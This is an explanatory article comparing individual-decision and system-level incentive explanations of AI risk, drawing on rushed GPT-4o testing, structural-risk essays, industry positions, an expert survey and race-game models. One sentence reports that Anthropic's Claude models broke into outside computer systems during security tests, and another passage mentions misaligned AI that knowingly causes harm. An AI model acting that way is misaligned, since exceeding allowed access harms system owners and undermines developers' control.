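# Individual Decisions and System-Level Incentives in Arguments about AI Risk

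## What does it mean to explain AI risk by decisions or by incentives?

People who expect serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about its causes. The harms they discuss range from faulty products to human extinction. Some point to decisions by particular people and companies, such as a chief executive who releases a product too early, a researcher who agrees to build it, or a minister who declines to regulate it. Others point to the rivals, investors, career ladders and laws around those people, which would lead almost anyone in the same position to act similarly. Historians and social scientists have long had the same argument about wars and economic crises, and much of the vocabulary used in the AI debate comes from them.

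OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 can be explained both by individual decisions and by incentives. According to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Sun Journal, some members of the company's safety team felt pressure to rush a new testing protocol for catastrophic dangers, such as help with building bioweapons. OpenAI's leaders had already set the launch date. The company invited employees to a launch party before testing began, and one person familiar with the matter complained that the planning came "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* reported that the tests took a single week and quoted a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, who conceded that this was "just not the best way to do it".

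So far, this explanation is about judgment. OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, picked a date and kept to it. They could have picked a later one, and a more cautious chief executive might have.

Fortune (2024) reported facts that support a different explanation. OpenAI timed its GPT-4o demonstration to draw attention away from Google, which was due to show new features of its Gemini chatbot later that week. Fortune also described relentless pressure to release products, which strained the research and safety teams. This kind of explanation usually also includes investors, who fund companies like OpenAI because they expect them to grow fast. Any other chief executive would have faced the same Google event, the same investors and the same disadvantage from coming second.

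Both accounts can be true in every detail, but the first implies that a different chief executive would have tested for longer, and the second that the testing would not have lasted much longer. The launch alone can't show which is right, but comparing two releases helps a little. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, summarising a Financial Times report, put the testing period at six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at days for o3, released in 2025. Its sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Altman led the company at both releases, so growing competition can explain the change, but a fixed trait of his can't. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one company, whose staff and methods also changed in those two years.

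### The two levels

Individual-level analysis explains or judges an outcome by the choices, beliefs and character of particular people or organisations. System-level analysis explains it by the competition, rewards, rules and selection that shape what anyone in a given position would do.

"Individual" can mean an employee, a company or a state, depending on the level being considered. A company is an individual in its market, but to its employees it is a system that sets deadlines and decides whom to promote. Similarly, a state is a system to the companies under its laws and an individual among other states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert assessment, describes competition between companies and between governments that increasingly treat AI development as economically and strategically important.

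The level inside the company gets less attention, which Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) try to correct in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. Normalization of deviance happens when people in an organisation come to accept departures from their own safety rules because nothing has gone wrong yet. They compare the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and argue that AI companies face the same dynamics however capable their models become. An economist studying the market would see this as an individual-level account, since the trouble lies inside particular firms, but a junior engineer at one of those firms would see it as a system-level account. The OpenAI testers in 2024 were in the engineer's position because they had to treat the launch date their leaders chose as fixed. Calling a problem "systemic"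 therefore explains very little unless the speaker says which system they mean.

### Four questions that need separate answers

Arguments about the GPT-4o launch, and about AI risk generally, tend to run together questions that each level may answer differently.

| Question | Individual-level answer | System-level answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why did it happen? | The leaders fixed a date before they had test results. | Google's event made an early launch pay. |
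| What will happen next? | It depends on what these leaders learned from the criticism. | Tests will stay short while rivals are close. |
| Who is responsible? | Those who set the date and held to it. | Also those who could change the rules of the market and have not. |
| What should change? | The leaders' minds, or the leaders. | The minimum testing that the law demands of every developer. |

The same person can explain AI risk by both decisions and incentives. An insurer can predict fairly well how many drunk drivers will crash on New Year's Eve without excusing any of them. Similarly, someone may expect competition to lead to short safety tests and still hold the executives responsible. Whether incentives reduce blame is a moral question that predictions can't settle. The best remedy may also be at a different level from the cause. If incentives caused the rushed testing but legislation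 would take five years, persuading one chief executive may be the most useful thing to do this year. A testing law might be the better remedy even when one reckless executive is the cause, because it would also cover future reckless executives.

### Incentive, equilibrium, selection

System-level explanations rely on a few ideas from economics and game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

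An incentive is a feature of a situation that makes one option more rewarding for the person or organisation choosing. The reward may be money, a promotion or the respect of colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a standard economic example. When harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, private companies have less reason to spend money preventing them. If somebody uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, the harm falls on the victim and does not appear as a cost in the developer's accounts. A firm that spends heavily on reducing such risks may also fall behind a faster rival. Incentives don't force a choice, and some people still choose the less rewarding option.

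An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. Suppose two companies each choose between long and short safety tests, and a company that tests for longer than its rival loses customers to it. If both run short tests, neither gains by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium, even if both would prefer that everyone ran long tests. An equilibrium isn't necessarily good or permanent. A law or a binding agreement can change the payoffs, and with them the equilibrium. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might end civilisation, states that individually rational competition does not guarantee the best collective level of safety, but need not reduce safety either, since liability, coordination and customers' demand for reliable products can all change the result. Game theorists have modelled AI races to work out which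 conditions produce which outcome.

A selection effect is a pattern produced by who enters, stays or succeeds, without anyone changing their mind. If the most worried researchers at an AI company resign, average opinion there shifts towards faster development, even though everyone who remains believes what they did before. From outside, this looks just like the result of an incentive, but the difference matters to anyone trying to reverse it. A bonus for caution may influence staff who respond to bonuses, but it doesn't bring back the researchers who left.

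### Accidents, misuse and structure

The best-known version of this distinction in the AI literature comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), a short essay by Zwetsloot and Dafoe on the website Lawfare. They observed that analysts had come to sort AI risks into accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system behaves in ways nobody intended. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, had used "accident" for harmful behaviour that emerges when, for instance, designers give a system the wrong objective. Misuse covers cases where people use AI unethically, usually with malice, such as making a deepfake to disrupt an election.

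Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. Remedies then focus on that step too, as with ethics guidelines for engineers or punishment for culprits. Many causal chains are longer. Their example is the European railway network of 1914, whose interlocking timetables meant that governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, this helped turn largely defensive decisions into a world war. If that reading is right, the railways contributed to a catastrophe even though they ran as designed and nobody misused them.

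The essay applies what it calls a structural perspective to such cases. To separate structure from agency, it imagines changing one agent's behaviour, for example by removing a malicious person's motive or access, or by making an engineer more patient and competent. If the chance of harm drops a lot, the agent explains the risk; if it stays about the same, the structure does. The essay suggests that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

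AI can change the structure in which people compete. If AI helped one country track another's hidden missiles, for example, the second country could no longer count on being able to retaliate after an attack, and in a crisis it would be under pressure to strike first. That would raise the risk of nuclear war even if none of the weapons contained AI. Structure can also change what people do with AI, as it did before the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing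 the unit. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, later added feedback loops to the scheme, in which the two directions of influence make each other worse.

The Uber case is difficult for the thought experiment because the victim would probably have lived if the engineers had left the brake on, so changing one small group's behaviour would have prevented the harm. However, the 2019 test concerns the level of risk rather than a single event. A careful engineer could have prevented this crash, but the pressure that produced it would still have affected every other engineer in the unit. The result also depends on who counts as the agent. The chief executive could have relieved that pressure for the whole unit, but was part of the structure from the engineers' point of view.

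Later writers have not always separated the level of risk from the single event. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Dafoe co-wrote, sets out Google DeepMind's plan for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people across most kinds of task. It lists four areas of risk: misuse; misalignment, where the AI knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent; mistakes, where the AI causes harm without knowing; and structural risks. Structural risks are harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and that a change in one person's behaviour, or in one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented. This definition applies to particular harms, and it excludes the Uber crash. Shah and colleagues warn that their four areas overlap and leave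 gaps.

A diagram in the same paper describes structural harms as those where "no single agent is at fault". That is a claim about who is responsible, whereas the definition is about what to change. The claim doesn't follow from the definition, because ten companies may each be at fault for a harm that none of them could have prevented alone.

The DeepMind plan then leaves structural risks out of scope, because they often call for new norms or institutions that a single developer can't easily supply. That is reasonable for one company's technical plan, but it means that the most detailed safety plans, which come from frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level), may cover these risks least. The older two-way split also persists in academic work. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) weighs the danger of AI that departs from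 its makers' intentions against the danger of AI that obeys people who misuse it, and discusses the social factors at the end.

### A category or a way of looking?

As the phrase "structural risk" spread, people began to use it for different things. Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone tried to sort out these uses in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. Their main clarification is that structure is first of all a perspective, which involves looking for incentives that make people, even competent and well-meaning ones, more likely to do something harmful. We can ask how much incentives contribute to a given risk, and how much changing them would reduce it compared with other measures. But because anyone can examine any risk in this way, it makes no sense to ask what share of the danger from AI is structural.

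On this view, structural causes overlap with accidents and misuse. The Uber crash involved some incompetence as well as bad incentives. When language models spread and others use them for mass misinformation, the causes include both malice and the rewards researchers get for publishing. Clarke and Whittlestone also describe stories with neither malice nor incompetence, in which people hand more and more control to AI systems because that is the only way to stay competitive.

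David Krueger, an AI researcher, objected in a comment that even this gave the old framing too much credit. Krueger argued that the Uber engineers must have realised that switching off the brake would make the car less safe, so they had decided to put looking good ahead of safety, and "accident" was the wrong word for that. Clarke largely agreed, and went further. Clarke now thought that when something goes wrong, the cause can be malice, incompetence or incentives, and is often a complicated mixture of all three. It is unclear what it means to sort cases by what they "mostly" are, and doing so adds confusion. This seems right as a rule for analysing cases, but a person who only ever reports a mixture can't say which cause to remove first. It is hard to decide that without some estimate of how much each cause contributed.

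Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, set out the objection in full ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). Krueger expects companies to deploy AI recklessly and negligently, as they do with any technology that harms third parties when no regulation stops them. He argues that calling the result an accident absolves people who should have known better, while calling it misuse suggests a villain, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Most people are somewhat selfish, and so will accept some existential risk in return for a large personal benefit. Krueger thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change", and recommends Clarke and Whittlestone's post as a primer, although that post advises against making claims about how much of the risk is structural.

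Rohin Shah, who later led the DeepMind paper, replied that the words have the opposite effect. When a company releases a product and it fails, people call the event an accident and blame the company, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX. "Structural" sounds to Shah like a statement that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point and conceded that there was a rhetorical case against talk of structure, but still thought "structural" often described reality better. Krueger worried that without the term, people would conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and would miss the incentives that reward developers for being less careful.

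Part of this disagreement is about what the word "accident" implies. Steven Byrnes, another participant, pointed out that President Carter's commission on the "accident" at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame. Beyond the wording, Krueger and Shah are worried about different questions in the table above, so both can be right. Shah worries that people will mistake a structural explanation of the cause for an answer about who is responsible, while Krueger worries that they will mistake an explanation that names a culprit for an answer about what to change.

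The discussion under Clarke and Whittlestone's post also produced a finer scale, borrowed from law, to fill the gap between malice and bad luck:

- intent
- oblique intent, where the harm is a known side effect
- recklessness, where the person knows there is a chance of harm
- negligence, where the person should have known
- accident, where nobody could have expected them to know

The scale is useful, but it measures only what an individual actor knew and wanted. An executive who knowingly risks other people's safety is reckless on this scale whether competition made caution ruinous or merely inconvenient, so the scale needs to be paired with a separate account of incentives.

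### Older versions of the argument

Zwetsloot and Dafoe took the terms "structure" and "agency" from social science, where structure means the lasting arrangements that limit people's options and agency means people's capacity to choose for themselves. Sociologists have argued for more than a century about which comes first. Many now hold that institutions shape what people do, and that people's actions in turn sustain or change institutions.

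Scholars of war and diplomacy worked out a more practical version. In *The Level-of-Analysis Problem in International Relations*, the political scientist J. David Singer (1961) complained that his colleagues moved between individuals, nations and the whole international system as convenient, a habit he called "vertical drift". The paper compares how useful two of these levels, the international system and the single nation, are for describing, explaining and predicting. These tasks are separate, since most people can predict that pressing the accelerator will make a car go faster without being able to explain why.

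Singer argued that each level unavoidably distorts in its own way. An observer who studies the whole system tends to exaggerate its power over its members and to treat them as identical. Such an observer can record that nations under a certain pressure behave in a certain way, but can't show that the pressure caused the behaviour without looking at what happens inside them. An observer who studies single nations gets richer detail and better explanations, but overstates the differences between nations and tends to find the virtues at home and the vices among adversaries. Both habits are easy to imagine in arguments about AI companies, where one person insists that every laboratory will behave alike and another divides them into responsible and reckless ones and favours one of the responsible laboratories.

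Singer did not say which level is better. He allowed scholars to use different levels in different studies, but not to switch levels within a study or simply add together findings from different levels. "When two great powers are in conflict, the system tends to split into two camps" describes the system, while "A great power in conflict with an equal presses its weaker neighbours to join it" describes a nation. Both describe the same events, but each needs its own kind of evidence, and a scholar has to translate one into the other before they can support a common theory. The AI counterparts would be "close races shorten safety tests" and "an executive who expects a rival's launch moves their own ahead of it". To infer the first from the second, one has to show that executives generally know how close their rivals are, that they expect to lose something by coming second, and that the time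 they save comes out of testing.

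## Who in the field argues at which level?

People who write about AI risk seldom say which level they are arguing at, but their recommendations usually show it. Those who want careful people to run the AI companies, or to leave them, think individual decisions can change the outcome, while those who want a treaty or a different economic system think the situation largely determines those decisions. Most of the debate falls into five positions, and the proponents of each accuse the others of overlooking something.

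| Position | Level | What it recommends | What it says others overlook |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful developers improve the outcome | Individual | Build at the frontier and set an example | A company that falls behind has little influence on its rivals |
| Taking part is the problem | Individual | Leave the companies, or never join | Worried people who join the race still speed it up |
| Competition is the problem | System: rival companies and states | Rules that bind every competitor | Good intentions count for little when caution means losing |
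| The economic system is the problem | System: ownership and profit | Democratic control of AI | The main conflict is between making AI profitable and making it serve people |
| Institutions and deployment matter most | System: regulators and the organisations that use AI | Stronger defences across society | Many slow steps separate a new capability from its effects |

### Joining the frontier or refusing to

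Dario Amodei makes the best-known argument for taking part. He is chief executive of Anthropic, a frontier developer founded by former OpenAI staff who worried about safety. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, published a list of Anthropic's recent conduct and questioned what sort of company it really was. In his reply, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei describes the company's strategy as a "race to the top" and says that Anthropic raises the bar for the whole industry by showing that AI can be built responsibly. He says this works far better when the company is at the frontier, and that a good fraction of what Calvin criticises follows from trying to stay there.

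Calvin's list includes deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. It also includes a new version of Anthropic's safety policy, which dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had cost Anthropic money. The company had supported SB 53, a California AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular. It had also put strict safeguards against biological risks on its models, delayed a model called Mythos, and refused to sell to companies based in China.

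Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety. It is weaker evidence of a race to the top, which requires rivals to raise their own standards in response, because most of the items describe only what Anthropic did. SB 53 did affect rivals, but it did so because it was a law.

In October 2026, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. The researcher Jacob Coxon had already resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade" (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*).

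In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin, Lovely (2024) presents one argument for refusing. It starts from the "unilateralist's curse", a term for situations in which one actor can ruin things for a whole group. If several biologists discover how to make a disease deadlier, only one of them has to publish for the method to become public. Similarly, many people came to fear that AI would end human life, and the few who started companies to build it anyway were unusually ambitious and willing to gamble. This selection effect would leave frontier AI development to the worried people whom the danger deterred least.

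Lovely also describes how warning about AGI can speed up its development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher best known for arguing that AGI could kill everyone, now wants to shut down work on it, but he helped DeepMind get early funding from the investor Peter Thiel. Sam Altman has credited him with this and with a "critical" role in the decision to start OpenAI, which is now, like DeepMind, a leading developer.

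Amodei and Bengio both argue at the level of individual decisions. Both think it matters who builds AI, but they disagree about whether careful people should take part. They disagree largely about the marginal effect, meaning the difference one person or organisation makes once everyone else has responded. A system-level critic would tell both that this effect is small, because someone else would take the job or the place at the frontier. If the critic is right, the case for joining fails because it depends on the outcome being better, but someone could still refuse because they don't want a hand in the harm.

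Part of the dispute is about how hard it is to control advanced AI, rather than about levels. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic looks great to someone who thinks the problems of AI safety are hard but within reach of the company's methods. To someone who thinks the problems are well beyond those methods, things look "rather grim for everyone". Two people could therefore agree about Anthropic's leaders and its market and still disagree about whether to work there.

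### Rules that bind every competitor

Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the 2019 essay on structural risk, treats AI governance as the study of how humanity can best manage the transition to advanced AI. This includes describing which institutions shape the incentives of those who develop and use AI, and working out what those institutions ought to be. His main worry about competition is that developers and countries that believe they are in a winner-take-all race will each have a strong incentive to cut corners on safety.

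Dafoe thinks this applies to more than safety. Competition pushes people to give up things they value, such as privacy or relative equality, whenever doing so gives them an advantage. Dafoe calls this value erosion. It can happen without a culprit, just as it is hard to blame any one person for the urban sprawl and climate change that followed from the combustion engine.

One objection is that competition often improves safety, since customers pay extra for safe cars and baby products. Manufacturers who left out seat belts were also giving customers what they wanted, since only 2 percent of buyers took them when Ford offered them as a $27 option. On this view, the real problem with AI is that it endangers people who didn't choose to buy it. Dafoe accepts that harm to outsiders makes a race much worse, but replies that a close race can also lead competitors to accept more danger to themselves.

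If competition is the cause, a rule that exempts one strong competitor leaves the others with a reason to break it. In line with this reasoning, Yudkowsky told Lovely that all AI hardware should go into a limited number of data centres under international supervision, with a treaty that applies equally to companies, militaries and intelligence agencies. Dafoe is much less definite, and predicts that any plan for the international control of AI written many years in advance will almost certainly fail. He recommends building up a body of experts who can adapt to whatever situation arises and whom those in power trust.

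The belief that the race can't be stopped can also support racing harder, because anyone who holds it has a reason to prefer winning the race to regulating it. According to Sinha, President Trump said at the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that a purported arms race with China now serves to justify dropping well-tested methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable. American nuclear researchers devised those methods during an actual arms race with the Soviet Union, so rivalry between states doesn't by itself make safety standards impossible. Talk of a race can also become an incentive to race if it persuades people that their rivals won't hold back.

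### Is capitalism the cause?

Lovely also explains where the competitors' motives come from. He notes that the three leading AI laboratories of early 2024 all began as independent, mission-driven organisations and came to depend on very large companies. Google owned DeepMind, Anthropic had taken up to $6 billion from Google and Amazon, and Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI in return for 49 percent of its for-profit arm. A developer at one of the laboratories told Lovely that its leaders mostly wanted profit as a way to raise funds, but investors then pressed for more profit. When DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017, Google raised their pay and stock awards, and they stayed.

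The most striking case in the article is Altman's dismissal from OpenAI. The company's founders had given it a nonprofit board with a legal duty to humanity so that it could resist profit incentives. The board fired Altman on 17 November 2023. Microsoft then offered jobs to every OpenAI employee, and the vast majority threatened to accept unless Altman came back. The dismissal had also disrupted a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned in less than a week, and most of the directors who had fired him lost their seats.

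Lovely notes that later reporting traced Altman's dismissal to the board's mistrust of him, though the episode is often described as money overriding safety. The firing therefore needs an individual-level explanation. Money helps to explain why the firing was reversed, although Altman also seems to have been popular with the staff.

Blaming capitalism leads to different remedies than blaming competition. A company with no rivals would have nobody to race, but it could still profit by letting the public bear its risks. If profit is the cause, an agreement between companies to slow down would solve only part of the problem. Lovely wants people on the left to take the prospect of very powerful AI seriously, and warns that they will otherwise give up their say in what happens. The publisher of Lovely's later book, *Obsolete*, promises a plan for deciding AI's future democratically. In *My Cover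 Story in Jacobin*, a summary of the article, Lovely complains that the bitter argument between people who fear extinction and people who fight AI's existing harms hides the more important divide, over whether to make AI "more profitable" or "more human".

States without capitalism have raced too. The Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons, and in 1980 it spent a larger share of its national income on research and development than the United States did. It wasn't noticeably safer either, as the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk and the Chernobyl reactor accident showed. In China today, the state sets many of the AI industry's priorities, and its goals include security and national strength as well as growth.

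Lovely has answered that the article describes the world as it is and makes few claims about other systems, but finds it interesting that corporations run all the leading laboratories. Governments have to weigh economic and military advantage against stability and popular support, which AGI might threaten, while a firm mainly sees the chance to replace expensive labour. Another argument is that private owners of computers collect the income from them, whereas officials in a planned economy could order the same computers but would gain little personally.

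The Soviet record refutes the claim that dangerous races need capitalism, but not the claim that capitalism makes this particular race faster. Lovely's article makes both kinds of claim. The Soviet example is consistent with one of its headings, "Capitalism Makes It Worse", but the article's last line, "it's capitalism versus humanity", is much harder to defend. The example also comes from military rivalry, so it supports those who blame competition between states more than it supports those who think economic systems don't matter.

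### Why the laboratories may matter less

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the debate pays too much attention to the companies that build AI models. They set out their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will change society over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They expect the change to take decades because somebody has to turn a new method into a product, and organisations then have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, until their owners rebuilt them around production lines.

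Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it, so they expect institutions such as hospitals, regulators and employers to make most of the important decisions. They agree that companies often race to the bottom on safety, and give the American garment, meatpacking and steamboat industries as examples. In each case firms could leave others to bear the consequences of poor safety, and the race stopped once regulation made the firms bear them. They expect AI races to differ from sector to sector and want rules for each sector.

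Narayanan and Kapoor's main modern example is the self-driving car. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think that poor safety helped to cause these commercial failures. The sample is only four companies, though, and the fourth, Tesla, was still in the market despite facing lawsuits over its own aggressive approach. In social media, by contrast, competition from TikTok pushed its rivals towards feeds that rely more on recommendation algorithms, whatever their effect on users. They suggest that the two industries differ partly because people can trace a car crash to the car's maker far more easily than a social harm to a feed.

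They also doubt that countries will race each other into unsafe uses of AI, because accidents mostly harm the country that allowed them. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but there was no equivalent race for nuclear power. However, they leave military AI out of their analysis, and much of the worry about rivalry between states concerns military power, so the essay can't settle that part of the disagreement.

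Their main recommendation is resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketing campaign from a fraud, so they would rather improve email filters and browser protections than rely on the model to refuse. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, extends the argument. It argues that restrictions on who may release powerful models depend on a single chokepoint, and that adversaries can match the most advanced capabilities within months. They also give a system-level explanation for why governments neglect resilience, which is that the executive branch can restrict a company by itself, while resilience needs legislators, agencies and many local organisations to act together.

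That essay replied to Thompson's (2026) *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Thompson, a journalist, accepts that AI will change the labour market slowly, but worries about dangerous abilities that emerge without even the developers expecting them. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Slow adoption therefore offers no protection against misuse, and their case on misuse depends on whether defences can keep up. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. This raises a further difficulty, because harm can come from a laboratory's own testing as well as from its customers.

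The position has changed slightly. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will study the prospects of such a discontinuity and the bottlenecks that slow AI's effects. They now call advanced AI "transformative", but they still describe resilience as the most neglected defence. They accuse many AI chief executives of technological determinism, the view that superintelligence will remove every bottleneck.

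### Holding more than one position

Many people have a view at each level. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said he didn't think "that intentions particularly matter" under intense competitive pressure. Lovely calls it ironic that Hendrycks was also the safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The two positions are consistent, since a person can think that intentions matter little on average and still expect to do some good in a particular job. Amodei runs a company on the theory that its example will spread, and he has also proposed rules for the whole industry.

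Dafoe thinks the level that deserves more attention depends on how AI develops. If one group might suddenly build a superintelligent system, it makes sense to concentrate on the few groups most likely to do so, and on their culture and competence. If AI spreads through the economy as electricity did, the risks and the opportunities to reduce them spread too, and ordinary institutions have more of the work to do. Dafoe also thinks individuals played a large part in the failure to bring nuclear weapons under international control in 1946. The most serious American plan depended on the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer, but Bernard Baruch, who presented it, distorted it and argued for it badly.

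Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, give some idea of how a larger group of specialists combines these views. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and again assuming that companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The highest level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in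 losses.

| Risk | Mean severity out of 5, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic efforts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

Competitive dynamics tied for the highest severity, and its chance of catastrophe fell by more than half in the more hopeful scenario. That scenario assumes that companies and governments make the effort to reduce the risk, but competition is supposed to be what stops them. The 7 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that they will make the effort, or that competition is one of the easier risks to reduce.

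The categories in the ranking also overlap. The study defines competitive dynamics as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, so the resulting harm could also count under dangerous capabilities or cyberattacks. Clarke and Whittlestone had warned against treating structure as one category of risk among others, and a ranking that does so can't show how much of the other risks comes from competition. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, competitive dynamics did not make the top five. The percentages may also be unreliable, because the participants were specialists in AI risk with no tested record as forecasters, and people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their colleagues.

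The experts gave their highest responsibility ratings to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated users and the wider public as the most vulnerable to AI's risks but much less responsible for dealing with them. So the panel rated competition as a severe risk and still held the competitors responsible. But each responsibility rating combined who ought to act, who is able to act, and who contributes to the harm. A high score for developers could mean that the experts blame them or only that they think developers are well placed to help.

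Saeri and colleagues conclude that voluntary action by developers won't be enough, because a company that slows down for safety bears the losses itself while society at large benefits. They also worry that competition tempts developers to press governments for weaker regulation. Developers and governments, the two groups that the experts hold most responsible, could then fail together.

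## When do competitive incentives make racing the rational choice?

Whether a company loses by slowing down depends on what its rivals do and on how much of the danger it would bear itself. In a simple game that shows how the two combine, two developers each choose between racing and pausing. The scores below measure how much a developer values each outcome, leaving the danger aside. If both pause, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1, because both spend heavily and neither gets ahead.

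Racing risks a catastrophe that would hurt both developers. If only one races, the expected loss to each is c. If both race, it is 1.5c, because two hurried projects are more dangerous than one.

| A developer's payoff when | c = 0.5 | c = 1.5 | c = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both pause | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Its rival races alone | −0.5 | −1.5 | −3 |
| Both race | 0.25 | −1.25 | −3.5 |

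At c = 0.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting (here, racing) whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. If the rival pauses, racing yields 3.5 and pausing yields 3; if the rival races, racing yields 0.25 and pausing yields −0.5. So both race and get 0.25 each, although each would get 3 if both paused.

At c = 1.5, the game is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each player wants to cooperate if the other does and to defect if the other defects. A developer now does better by pausing if its rival pauses (3 against 2.5), but still does better by racing if its rival races (−1.25 against −1.5). Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria, and the developers may end up in mutual racing, the worse of the two, even though neither wants to race alone. At c = 3, pausing is better whatever the rival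 does.

The game changes type at c = 1 and at c = 2. The prize for winning is the same for every value of c, so rivalry alone doesn't make racing rational. Between 1 and 2, the game is a trust dilemma, and a developer should pause only if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is above 2/c − 1. That threshold is 82 percent at c = 1.1 but only 33 percent at c = 1.5, so some trust dilemmas are much harder to escape than others.

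The result depends on two assumptions about the danger. One is that c counts only the developers' own losses, so a catastrophe that also killed a billion other people would leave the table unchanged unless the developers cared about those people. The other is that a second racer adds danger. If the cost were c whether one or both raced, a developer facing a racing rival would get 1 − c by racing and −c by holding back, so it would race no matter how large c was.

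### How much safety to give up

Real developers also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

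A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than reducing safety, because giving up safety gains a team at most one point.

As one would expect, the danger falls when skill matters more and when enmity is lower, and it usually rises with the number of teams. The surprising result concerns what teams know about each other. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

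| Enmity and maximum capability | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

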